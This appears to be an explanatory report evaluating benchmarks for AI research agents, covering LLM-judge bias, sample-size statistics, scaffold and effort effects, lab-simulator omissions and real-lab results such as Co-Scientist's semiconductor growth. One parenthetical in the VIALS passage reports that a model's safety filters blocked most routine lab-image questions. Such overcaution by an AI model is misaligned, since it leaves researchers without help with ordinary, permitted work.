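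Wiemann and colleagues argue that the judge probably did not favour the related model, Claude Opus 4.7. The judge gave GPT-5.5 higher marks when agents had 2, 4 or 8 rounds of experiments, and Claude Opus 4.7 moved ahead only at 16. This makes a large bias unlikely. But if the judge added just 0.03 to the mark for every explanation by a Claude model, that would be enough to put Claude Opus 4.7 ahead at 16 rounds, and GPT-5.5 could still lead clearly in the shorter tests. They accept that their evidence is not conclusive and suggest averaging the marks of several judges.

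Small biases also matter more when there is a pass mark. An explanation in DiscoverPhysics needs nine marks out of ten, so one generous mark can turn a fail into a pass. Wiemann and colleagues call their pass marks "somewhat arbitrary" and also report the average scores, which depend less on a single mark.

Wan and Zhu tested their judge more thoroughly. It runs on DeepSeek-flash, which is also one of the models being tested. They first had it score the same runs three times. For 19 of 20 runs by Claude Opus 5.5, the three scores were either all zero or all nonzero, and scores typically varied by 2.4 points out of 100.

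They then had Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash mark the same 20 runs. The two judges agreed on 19 of the pass verdicts. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}=\frac{0.95-0.71}{1-0.71}=0.83$$

A kappa of 0.83 is high, but one verdict was much more common than the other, which is why chance agreement is as high as 71%. The figures imply that one judge gave the rarer verdict three times and the other four times, so the test had few cases that could reveal much about whether the judges agree.

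All 20 runs were by DeepSeek-flash, and in the one disagreement DeepSeek-flash passed a run that Opus 5.5 failed. The same happened once in a separate set of ten DeepSeek-flash runs. Two cases are too few to show that DeepSeek-flash favours its own runs. It may be more lenient with every model, which would not affect the ranking. Having both judges mark other models' reports would help to distinguish these two explanations.

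Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. To check for this, Wan and Zhu sorted 126 reports as correct or incorrect by comparing them with the hidden truth, without looking at their scores. On 19 of the 21 tasks that had both kinds, every correct report had scored higher than every incorrect one. However, DeepSeek-flash did most of the sorting, and people checked only 29 borderline labels. A larger sample marked by human experts would be better evidence.

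### How much can 18 attempts show?

On Autonomous Science Bench, GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of 18 attempts (72%) and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 (67%). To see how much these figures could owe to luck, one can calculate a Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. If an agent passes a share p̂ of n attempts, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

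with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For GPT-6 Astra, p̂ is 0.722 and n is 18:

$$\frac{0.722+0.107\pm1.96\sqrt{0.0111+0.0030}}{1.213}=\frac{0.829\pm0.233}{1.213}$$

The interval is about 49% to 88% for GPT-6 Astra and 44% to 84% for Opus 5.5, so the results give no good reason to think that either model is better. If the true rates were 72% and 67%, an experiment would need about 1,100 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an average of $10.57 per attempt, the GPT-6 Astra attempts alone would cost more than $11,000.

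Eighteen attempts are enough to show larger differences. GLM-5.3 Flash passed two, which gives an interval of 3% to 33%, well below GPT-6 Astra's.

The Wilson interval is also sensible for perfect scores. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in one of Nadgir and colleagues' tests, which gives an interval of 91% to 100%. The interval for the two judges' agreement on 19 of 20 runs is 76% to 99%.

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but GPT-6 Astra's 18 attempts were three tries at each of six campaigns. The table shows how many of the three tries passed for each campaign.

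| | Nuclease | Biosensor | Propylene | Suzuki | Oxygen evolution | Coercivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Three tries at the nuclease campaign show how reliably an agent solves that campaign, but provide little evidence of how it would do on a new one. In the extreme case, an agent always passes or always fails a given campaign, so the repeats add no information and there are effectively only six observations. Calculating GPT-6 Astra's interval from its six campaign averages widens it to roughly 38% to 100%. Even this is probably too narrow, because Wen and Liu did not draw the campaigns at random from all of experimental science.

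Which model comes first also depends on the choice of campaigns. Each model outscored the other on two campaigns, and they tied on the other two. Without the biosensor campaign, Opus 5.5 would lead by 12 passes to 11.

Adding new tasks usually improves a score's reliability more than repeating old ones. With 52 tasks in TwinLab-Bench, Wan and Zhu could compare models task by task, which removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. They found a statistically clear difference in 66 of the 75 pairs of contestants whose averages differed by at least ten points.

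However, most of these contestants ran only once, and results vary between runs. DeepSeek-flash averaged 15.9, 21.4 and 21.9 in three runs of the whole benchmark, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro averaged 18.0, 13.1 and 11.0. MiMo would have looked better if each had run only once. Part of its later drop may come from a change in the environment's rules after its first run.

### Scaffold, effort and cost

The choice of scaffold can affect a score more than the choice of model. The table shows two models' scores on the corrected version of CORE-Bench with different scaffolds. Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding tool, Claude Code is Anthropic's, OpenCode works with models from several companies, and CORE-Agent is the benchmark's own scaffold.

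| | Codex CLI | Claude Code | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | Not tested | 85% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | 92% | 82% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores far higher than GPT-5.4 when both use CORE-Agent, but about the same when both use OpenCode. GPT-5.4's score fell by 44 percentage points when it moved from Codex CLI to CORE-Agent at the same reasoning effort. Of the three scaffolds tested with each model, CORE-Agent was the best for Claude Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.4, so no single scaffold gives a neutral comparison.

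A poorly matched scaffold can make a benchmark score very misleading. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 with CORE-Agent solved 26.7% of the original CORE-Bench tasks. Nadgir and colleagues later ran GPT-5 at the same effort with Codex CLI on the corrected tasks, and it solved 84.6%. Some of the gain comes from the corrections, but a reader relying on the 2025 score would have greatly underestimated the model's ability.

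Reasoning effort matters too. The table gives TwinLab-Bench scores at two settings, with the total cost of running the agent on the 52 tasks.

| Model | Higher effort | Lower effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.2 ($141) | 30.9 ($93) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.7 ($46) | 26.1 ($23) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.7 ($60) | 16.5 ($29) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.6 ($3) | 5.4 ($2) |

At the lower setting, Opus 5.5 drops to the level of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 30.7 at high effort. Spending more doesn't always raise the score: GPT-6 Astra cost $309 and did no better than GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost $46.

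Benchmarks often compare models at different effort settings. On Autonomous Science Bench, Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort and passed 67% of its 18 attempts, which cost $173. Sonnet 5.5 ran at least one step lower and passed 11% of its 18, which cost $8. The gap in pass rates therefore reflects a difference in spending as well as in ability. Using each company's default setting doesn't solve the problem, because the defaults differ too. In DiscoverPhysics, the default was "medium" for GPT-5.5 and "high" for Claude Opus 4.7.

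Wan and Zhu plot each score against its cost, which at least lets readers compare models at similar prices. Ideally, benchmark builders would also run each model with several scaffolds and report the best result, because a model's worst result often reflects the scaffold more than the model.

### Tuning to the test

Developers often improve an agent by watching it fail on a benchmark and then changing its prompt, tools or time limits. Some of these changes make it better at research in general, but others only help with that benchmark's format and quirks.

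Scores can rise even if none of the changes helps. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a scaffold, each with a true success rate of 60%, on 18 attempts each. The best of the 20 will score about 81% on average, purely by luck. The developer may report that score, but the same version will probably score about 60% on new tasks.

The standard remedy is to withhold the test tasks from developers. *RSI-Forge* (2026), which turns published machine-learning papers into research tasks, provides a development set for trying out changes and scores the final submission on a separate test set. This works only if developers don't repeatedly submit new versions and pick the one with the best test score, which would turn the test set into a second development set.

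Nadgir and colleagues checked for tuning with a second set of CORE-Bench tasks, most of them from fields that the original did not cover, such as physics and engineering. Twelve configurations of Codex CLI averaged 94% on the corrected benchmark and 91% on the new tasks. With only 19 new tasks, the three-point difference could easily be chance, so there is little sign of tuning. But Codex CLI is a general coding tool, and testing CORE-Agent would have been more revealing because its developers built it for this benchmark.

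Training a model on a benchmark raises the same problem. Models passed many more DiscoverPhysics worlds in five attempts than in one, so Wiemann and colleagues think reinforcement learning could raise the scores. They warn that such a gain would show improvement on DiscoverPhysics, but not necessarily in scientific discovery.

### When benchmarks disagree

Bisht and colleagues argue that at least one of two benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard (the hardest level of CORE-Bench) and ReplicationBench, does not measure the intended ability well enough. They describe the two as methodologically similar, and cite a March 2026 paper by Savannah Thais and colleagues which found that performance on them is contradictory.

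The conclusion is plausible for CORE-Bench Hard, given the shortcuts and errors that Nadgir and colleagues later found in it, but conflicting scores alone don't prove it. The 44-point gap between two scaffolds shows that the same model can get contradictory results on a single benchmark. Similar methods can also require different abilities. An agent that can run a paper's code may be unable to write that code from the paper's description, so tests of the two skills could give conflicting scores and both be valid.

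The same may be true of Autonomous Science Bench and TwinLab-Bench, which show GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by different amounts. Calling either result a score for "research ability" would be a mistake.

Bisht and colleagues also criticise scientific benchmarks for rewarding single correct predictions instead of sustained investigation. Their criticism concerns ecological validity, the degree to which test tasks resemble real work. It applies more to exam-style tests than to environments where agents run several rounds of experiments, though those environments still have a fixed goal and take hours rather than months.

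### A checklist for reading a new score

- What does an agent score if it does nothing, guesses, or follows a fixed rule without looking at its results? A score of 60% is unimpressive if a fixed rule gets 55%.
- Has anyone read the logs of successful runs to see how the agents got their answers?
- If a language model marked the answers, is it related to a contestant, and how often do human experts agree with it?
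- How many different tasks are there? Repeated attempts at the same few tasks don't make up for a small number.
- Which scaffold and effort setting did each model use, and what did the runs cost?
- Could the developers see the test tasks, or try many versions, before reporting a result?
- What did the agent have to decide for itself? The answer is often a better description of what the test measures than its name.

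## Which parts of laboratory work do simulations leave out?

After an agent requests an experiment in a physical laboratory, somebody has to do hours or days of work to get the result, and much of that work can go wrong without anyone noticing.

### One experiment, from protocol to conclusion

Molecular biologists often put a gene into bacteria so that the bacteria copy it. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes an experiment that did this with the gene for green fluorescent protein, carried on a small ring of DNA (a plasmid) called pUC19. GPT-5 proposed versions of the reaction that joins the gene to the plasmid, eight to ten at a time. Human scientists carried them out and counted the colonies, the visible spots that single bacteria grow into on a plate.

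The protocol for inserting a gene into a plasmid is short. A scientist mixes the gene and the opened plasmid with enzymes that join them, keeps the tube warm, and adds the product to bacteria. The scientist then spreads the bacteria on a plate with an antibiotic that kills any without a plasmid. The next day, the scientist counts the colonies, picks a few, and checks that they contain the gene by running their DNA on a gel, which sorts it by length into visible bands.

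A rule-based simulator can replace all of this with a formula that calculates a colony count from a recipe and adds random error. The table lists what the formula leaves out.

| Part of the work | What can happen in the cloning experiment | What a typical simulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Handling | The pipette delivers too little enzyme | Uses exactly the amounts requested |
| Contamination | Leftover plasmid without the gene also produces colonies | Treats every sample as pure |
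| Drifting instruments | The heating block runs cooler than it did last month | Adds random error, but no drift |
| Ambiguous images | Two colonies have merged, or a faint band may be a smudge | Returns a number or a line of text |
| Failed runs | The plate is empty and nobody knows which step failed | Returns a result for every valid request |
| Tacit skill | The bacteria die because someone mixed them too roughly | Carries out a command the same way every time |
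| Choice of what to record | Nobody notes that the enzyme sat out of the freezer | Logs everything that affects the result |

Some simulated laboratories include a few of the difficulties of real laboratory work that others leave out. TwinLab-Bench has a pipette that delivers too little liquid at small volumes, and in SlowLab an agent can't undo a bad planting.

A single result can reflect several of the things that simulations leave out. An empty plate could mean that the enzymes failed, that the bacteria were dead or that the plate had too much antibiotic, so scientists also prepare a plate of bacteria with intact pUC19. If that plate is empty too, the joining reaction is probably not the main problem.

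Controls also change how a colony count should be interpreted. In an invented example, recipe A gives 200 colonies and recipe B gives 120. In control runs without the gene, A gives 150 and B gives 10. Most of A's colonies therefore probably contain an empty plasmid, and B is the better recipe, with about 110 correct colonies to A's 50. If a simulator reports only the number of correct colonies, the agent never has to think of running these controls.

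### Reading gels and plates

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from published figures may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work, with its failed experiments and conflicting observations. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI drew the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. An agent has to interpret gels, colony plates, microscope images or instrument readings, find errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

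GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks with a high reasoning setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified two band patterns on a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high.

These errors would have very different consequences in a laboratory. A count that is 12% too high hardly matters when a scientist is looking for a recipe that doubles the yield. But if an agent picks the wrong colony, every later experiment uses the wrong bacteria. An average score doesn't show which kind of error an agent tends to make.

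Scores are lower on a stricter test. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026), in *VIALS*, asked models 161 questions about laboratory images, each with a short answer that is either right or wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with 26.5%. Counting cells and colonies was among the hardest areas, where no model exceeded 21.7%. (Claude Fable 5 has no score because its safety filters blocked most of the requests.)

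When the models failed, they had usually misread the image rather than misunderstood the biology. Depending on the model, 83% to 93% of failures were mistakes such as miscounting, reading the wrong lane of a gel or overlooking a feature. Misapplied scientific principles accounted for at most 6.4%. A language model classified the failures, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large.

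The best models answered just under 17% of the questions correctly in all three attempts. If every question had been equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that averaged 26.5% correct would have done this on only about 2% of the questions. The models therefore read some images reliably and repeatedly fail on others, so asking the same model again is a poor way to catch its mistakes.

Lau and colleagues write that experts find the tasks straightforward, but the team kept only questions where independent experts agreed on the answer or reached a consensus after further review. This makes the marking fair but excludes images on which competent scientists continue to disagree. A test with one correct answer per image can measure how well a model reads the image, but not whether it can identify images that are too unclear to use.

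### Twenty decisions about what to do next

After reading the data, a scientist has to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this step with 20 decisions from real records in drug discovery and genomics. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon work for Gamow Labs, a company that makes such tasks. An agent receives the files that existed at the time, without the laboratory's interpretation, and has to commit to a next step. Its score is the share of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria that its answer meets, and the criteria depend on what the laboratory decided.

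GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while three other agents met between 18% and 30%. The agents did best on criteria that required them to identify something, such as what an instrument had measured, and met 47% of these. They met only 21% of the criteria that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

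Low scores can mean that a task is unreasonable. To check for this, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added to each task a sentence pointing to evidence that GPT-6 Astra already had, without stating the answer. GPT-6 Astra then got all five right. The table shows its overall score on each task.

| Task | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
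| Choosing the next two experiments on a drug | 20% | 75% |
| Reviewing a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Finding RNA transcripts that may code for proteins | 50% | 82% |
| Weighing evidence on DNA motifs from several datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choosing how to prepare DNA for sequencing | 35% | 40% |

In the drug task, four compounds killed cells, and one of them strongly activated a signalling pathway called NF-κB. Nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the cell deaths. Four of the five agents designed that test but ranked it second. The hint was to "rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander."

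In the sequencing task, all five agents preferred a preparation with slightly longer DNA fragments at its peak. They ignored a broad shoulder in the trace, a sign that much of the DNA was uncut. After receiving the hint to consider the whole trace, GPT-6 Astra chose the laboratory's preparation, but its score rose by only one criterion out of 20.

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably recall it. In the drug task, though, most agents had already thought of the right experiment. They lacked a good reason to run it first, which is a matter of judgement, and the hint supplied that reason. The higher scores with the hint show that the weakness may be fixable, but they aren't a better estimate of what an agent can do unaided, because whoever wrote the hint had to know which feature of the records was decisive.

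Each hinted task was run only once, but GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to have got all five decisions right by luck. Even with a 50% chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt, it would get all five right only 3% of the time. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the same tasks, in place of the hint, would show whether the content of the hints caused the improvement.

Gamow Labs has a commercial interest in these results, because it offers to produce more tasks of this kind for partners and benefits if agents show a large weakness that seems fixable. The company also reworked tasks that a solver passed trivially, which makes the benchmark harder than an ordinary set of laboratory decisions. Because the criteria follow one laboratory's choice, an agent can lose marks for a different but sensible plan. Scoring biologists who worked from the same files would help show how often this happens.

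The name is also easy to confuse with others. FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, from 2024, is a set of 2,457 questions on biology research, and Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* is its successor. Neither shares tasks with the Gamow Labs test, so their scores can't be compared with scores on that test.

### How much skill is in the hands?

Tacit skill is know-how that people gain by doing a task and rarely write down. A language model can at best learn about it second-hand. Singhal, in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, describes a test of this skill by Benchling, which sells software to laboratories. Benchling studied thousands of real experiments to find the changes that made protocols work, then asked models to troubleshoot and improve the protocols. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% and GPT-5.6 scored 47.1%. Their answers sounded sensible but sometimes left out calibration, treated a visibly impure sample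 as pure, or missed a small change in technique that can ruin an experiment.

A trial with human beginners gives a rough idea of how much hands-on skill matters once the plan is right. In 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks, including cloning. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. The groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly, which some observers took as evidence that tacit skill was the obstacle.

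Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a second obstacle in the cloning task. In the language-model group, 60 people ordered materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 people succeeded, which suggested a 21% success rate at the bench. But many had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right. Their notebooks showed that 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of these also used the right method.

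Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded (41%). Of the 48 people who ordered materials and failed, 31 had a wrong plan and 17 had a workable one. Planning and bench work were both obstacles, but the size of each is uncertain. Some people with a wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway, and those who found a workable plan may also have been more careful workers.

The reanalysis also shows why it matters what is recorded. A notebook can show what people put in the tube, which may differ from what they requested on an order form. Without the notebooks, the researchers would have blamed poor technique for many of the beginners' failures that began with a wrong plan.

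### Robot arms in simulated laboratories

A separate group of simulators, *LabUtopia*, AutoBio and *Pipette*, includes physical handling. They mainly test whether a robot can carry out a task it has been given. *LabUtopia* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates solid objects, soft materials and liquids, so that a robot can pour or stir in a realistic scene. Its tasks, called LabBench (a third use of the name), range from single movements, such as grasping a container, to long sequences that also require moving around the laboratory. The best robot-control models of the time struggled with unfamiliar instruments, and small errors accumulated over long tasks. *Pipette* (2026) has 12 tasks, such as handling samples and opening equipment lids, and scores robots on whether they complete them.

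LabUtopia simulates chemistry less reliably than mechanics. When a robot mixes two substances, GPT-4o mini uses a database of 200 common chemicals to infer the result, including any colour change. The result looks realistic enough for the robot, but GPT-4o mini can get reactions wrong, so it would be a poor source of the hidden facts that an AI scientist has to discover in a research test.

*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) places AutoBio in the same group, as a benchmark that scores the completion of protocol steps. Its own simulator combines handling with discovery. An agent controls a robot arm, sees through three cameras and must carry out 35 experiments in physics and chemistry without being told how. In one, it finds an unknown resistance by wiring a circuit and reading a voltmeter. An attempt succeeds only if the answer is accurate, every reading used to reach it came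 from an instrument during that attempt, and the agent has put unused parts back in place.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of seven agents and succeeded in 41.4% of the tasks. Four of the seven succeeded in fewer than 9%. To find out why, Gao and colleagues took over parts of the work:

| Help given to the agent | Effect |
|---|---|
| True distances to objects and automatic planning of the arm's path | Success rates changed by at most 10 percentage points |
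| Ready-made skills, such as grasping and placing | Four weaker agents gained 10 to 27 points, but none caught up with the best agent |
| The method for each experiment (five tasks) | None of three agents improved |
| Every physical operation carried out (same five tasks) | The same three agents rose from at most 20% to at least 70% |

The clearest result is in the last two rows, which cover five tasks where the agents could work out what to do but could not make the arm do it. A score that combined planning with control of the arm would have made them look like poor experimenters.

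But good handling was not always enough. In about half of their failed runs, the strongest agents collected enough valid readings but then gave an inaccurate answer or left the experiment incomplete. In the five tasks that ask for the best possible result, such as the strongest bridge, agents measured at most one design in 80% of runs. Similarly, Claude Opus 5.5 often stopped with budget left in TwinLab-Bench.

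### A correct movement and a spoiled specimen

A robot can perform every step of a protocol and still produce a worthless sample. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a November 2026 review by Xu, Wang and colleagues, separates the conditions a system commands from those it achieves and those its instruments observe. Suppose a program tells a heating block to hold the cloning reaction at 50 degrees. The sensor in the block reads 50, but the tube fits loosely and its contents reach only 44. The robot placed the tube correctly, so a benchmark that counts completed steps gives it full marks. But the enzymes work poorly, few colonies grow, and the agent rejects a good recipe.

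Xu and colleagues set out three conditions for a sound experiment. The experiment performed must be the one intended, its result must inform a belief or the next experiment, and the record must support the final claim. A system can meet one condition and fail another. For example, NASA's Perseverance rover used its autonomous navigation for about 90% of a 32.1-kilometre drive, which is good evidence about its driving but not about the rocks it drove to.

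Failed runs can also bias the remaining results. Xu and colleagues note that whether data is missing can depend on the outcome of an experiment. If thick mixtures tend to clog a robot's pipette, for example, most of the missing readings will be for thick mixtures. An agent that ignores the failures will draw its conclusions mainly from thin ones. A simulator that returns a result for every request can't test whether an agent notices this.

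One proposal is to count attempted actions, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately, because a single score can't show whether a system chose the wrong experiment or carried out the right one badly. A benchmark that scores only completed steps measures only the first of these. EmbodiedLab also checks the readings and the answer, but its specimens are simulated.

### The case for leaving parts out

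A test that included every part of laboratory work would be realistic but hard to interpret. If nothing grew on an agent's plate, its builders would have to find out whether the recipe, the pipetting or the incubator was at fault before they could judge the agent's reasoning. The EmbodiedLab comparison also depended on changing one kind of help at a time, and *ChemWorld* notes such controlled changes are hard to make in a physical laboratory.

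An agent may also never need to handle materials itself. In OpenAI's cloning experiment, human scientists did the physical work, and in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, GPT-5 worked with an automated laboratory from Ginkgo Bioworks. A simulator that carries out every request correctly is a reasonable model of working with skilled staff. For an agent with such staff, a low score for controlling a robot arm would be mostly irrelevant.

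This argument applies better to handling than to the other omissions. A technician can pipette for an agent, but the agent still has to interpret an unclear gel, ask for a control and decide whether an empty plate is evidence against the recipe. The cloning scientists also supplied some practical judgement when they postponed reactions that needed reagents they did not have in stock. Builders could restore much of this without simulating physical movement, by returning a photograph of the plate instead of a count, letting some runs fail without explanation, and including a technician's note that the enzyme had been left out overnight.

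## Do results in simulated laboratories predict results in real ones?

A simulated laboratory can be a useful test even if it leaves out pipetting, drifting instruments and failed runs, provided that the agents that do well in it also do well in a physical laboratory. This property is called predictive validity. A university can check the predictive validity of an entrance exam by comparing students' exam marks with their grades a year later. Researchers can check a simulated laboratory in the same way, by comparing each agent's simulated score with its results in a physical laboratory.

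None of the simulated benchmarks in the earlier sections includes results from real laboratories for the agents it ranks, so the evidence is indirect. The simulated scores and laboratory findings come from different systems working on different problems.

### A study with paired results

A direct test would give the same agents matched problems in simulated and real laboratories. A suitable task would be identifying the ions in a solution, which is one of the domains that Ríos-García and colleagues simulated. The reagents are cheap, and a chemist can prepare physical samples from known salts without telling the agent which ones. Each agent would work on some mixtures in the simulator and on others of similar difficulty in a real laboratory, with the same scaffold, reasoning effort and experimental budget.

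The real-laboratory half of the comparison would have to be blind. Technicians would carry out each request without knowing which agent sent it, and graders would not know which agent reached each conclusion or how it had scored in simulation. Otherwise, a technician who expects more from a well-known model might repeat a messy test for it but not for a rival.

Problems closer to real research are harder to arrange, because somebody has to know the answer but not have published it. A laboratory could use a problem it has solved but not yet published. It could also plant a fault, such as a diluted enzyme, and ask the agents why the reaction fails.

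The main obstacle is probably the number of physical experiments needed. Agents choose different experiments, so one agent's results can't be reused for another. Testing thirty agents on ten problems each, with 15 experiments per problem, would take 4,500 experiments. That is manageable with drops of reagent in test tubes, but not with crops that take 180 days to grow, as in SlowLab.

### Why six models are too few

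A cheaper study might compare only six models. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well their simulated and physical rankings agree:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of agents and $d_i$ is the difference between agent i's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. With six agents, the formula simplifies to $1-\sum d_i^2/35$. The table shows two imaginary outcomes.

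| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Sum of squared differences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in simulation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Rank in laboratory X | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Rank in laboratory Y | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0.83 |

Two rankings can agree by chance. Six agents can finish in 720 different orders, of which 12 match the simulated ranking at least as closely as laboratory X's does and another 12 are at least as close to its reverse. If simulated scores had no predictive value, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would therefore occur 3.3% of the time (24 in 720), which is below the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. For laboratory Y the figure is 5.8% (42 in 720), which is above the limit. With six agents, the correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant, and moving one agent from first place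 to third is enough to bring it below that.

A study of six models is thus likely to detect a correlation only if the simulator predicts real results almost perfectly. A true correlation of 0.5 would still be useful, but a study would need about 30 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Thirty models are easy to find in late 2026, but it is hard to find thirty independent ones because many come from the same few families and share most of their training.

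Adding problems is probably easier than adding models. Six agents with 40 problems each would give 240 pairs of simulated and real results, enough to examine whether an agent solves the same kinds of problem in a real laboratory as in simulation. A laboratory that already has an agent may care more about this than about whether the ranking holds.

### Stronger models do better at everything

Stronger models tend to write better code, pass more exams and run better experiments, so almost any hard test will predict their results in real laboratories to some extent. Even a high correlation between simulated and real results would therefore not show that the simulation measures anything specific to research.

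Researchers can allow for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores are related once a third is held constant. Let s be the simulated score, p the physical result, and g a measure of general ability, such as a score on coding tasks:

$$r_{sp\cdot g}=\frac{r_{sp}-r_{sg}\,r_{pg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sg}^2)(1-r_{pg}^2)}}$$

Suppose simulated scores correlate at 0.80 with physical results, and coding scores correlate at 0.90 with the simulated scores and 0.85 with the physical results. The partial correlation between simulated scores and physical results, controlling for coding scores, is then (0.80 − 0.765)/0.23, or about 0.15. In this invented case, despite the 0.80 correlation, the simulator adds very little to the prediction from coding scores, and a laboratory could have chosen its agent by coding scores alone.

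The correlation between simulated and real results also depends on which models a study includes. If a study included GPT-4o alongside the best models of 2026, nearly every test would rank GPT-4o near the bottom, which would raise the correlation. But a laboratory usually has to choose between models of similar strength, and it is much harder to predict which of those will do better.

### Three semiconductors at the first attempt

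*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026) describes tests in a real laboratory of Co-Scientist, Google's team of Gemini-based agents for proposing and testing hypotheses. In one test, Schmidgall and colleagues used the reasoning model Gemini 3 Deep Think to plan the growth of three semiconductors (MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂), each as a sheet one molecular layer thick. All three grew on the first attempt.

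The method was chemical vapour deposition, in which hot vapours react over a surface and leave a thin film. Haozhe Wang, whose laboratory at Duke University worked with Google, says in Sun Tao's *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (2026), an interview in *China Science Daily*, that this is difficult because published recipes often depend on one group's equipment and habits. A recipe that works in one furnace may fail in another. Wang's group combined published papers with the details of its own equipment, and the model produced within minutes a recipe to fit that equipment.

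People did much of the work, while the model chose the growth conditions, which Wang's students had expected to spend months finding by trial and error. Wang told Sun that this was not a fully closed loop, because people remain very important, and called it a collaboration that runs from the research goal to checking the data.

Wang compares the result with that expectation, which isn't a controlled comparison. A fairer test would give the same papers and the same furnace to an experienced grower and to a Bayesian optimiser, then have somebody measure the films without knowing who planned them. Wenbin Kang of City University of Hong Kong, whom Sun also interviewed, points out that optimisers find answers through repeated experiments, while Gemini used knowledge it already had. If the result holds up, Kang expects their efficiency to differ by orders of magnitude.

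Three successes in three attempts give a Wilson interval of 44% to 100% for the true success rate. Even this wide interval assumes that the attempts were independent, but the three materials are closely related, each combining molybdenum or tungsten with sulphur or selenium. A model that could run the furnace well enough to grow one of them had a good chance of growing the others.

The result also provides little evidence about the model's experimental reasoning. The model needed sound knowledge of published methods and good judgement about one laboratory's limits, which are valuable. But because every recipe worked on the first attempt, it never had to interpret a failure or revise a hypothesis. Most of the simulated tests measure those skills, and some withhold the published knowledge that made this success possible.

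### Two harder tests of Co-Scientist

Another of the August experiments was closer to research. Wang's group wanted to make an MXene, one of a family of layered metal carbides and nitrides, which it had never made before. The traditional starting material, titanium tetrachloride, is toxic and reacts violently with air. Co-Scientist suggested hexachloroethane instead, a powder that is fairly stable in air, and generated more than 200 recipes. After about 25 experiments, the researchers saw a peak that is characteristic of the target material.

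According to Wang, they didn't celebrate because one peak isn't enough to identify a material. The product is layered and shares important structural features with a known MXene, but Schmidgall and colleagues say that confirming its atomic structure will take further experiments. This half of the work therefore produced a promising lead after roughly 25 attempts, which a headline about success at the first attempt leaves out.

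Co-Scientist used a small number of images to predict how engineered *E. coli* bacteria would swarm at different doses of a chemical that switches on their added genes. Its predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements. The model can't have memorised these, so this is the clearest test of prediction among the three. But predicting measurements is only part of research, and this task didn't involve choosing a series of experiments.

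Outside groups can now try to repeat such work. In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it was opening Co-Scientist to individual researchers. Jiaheng Zhang of the National University of Singapore told Sun that the next tests should establish whether one success can be repeated at a steady rate and whether the approach works with other materials and equipment.

### What other systems have found

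Several other AI systems have results from physical laboratories. The table sets three of them beside the semiconductor experiment.

| Work | What the AI system did | What people did | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs (Co-Scientist) | Proposed and ranked existing drugs | Chose five from the top 30 and tested them | Three of the five killed leukaemia cells |
| Semiconductor growth (Co-Scientist) | Chose the growth conditions | Supplied the goal and the equipment's limits, and grew the films | All three materials grew |
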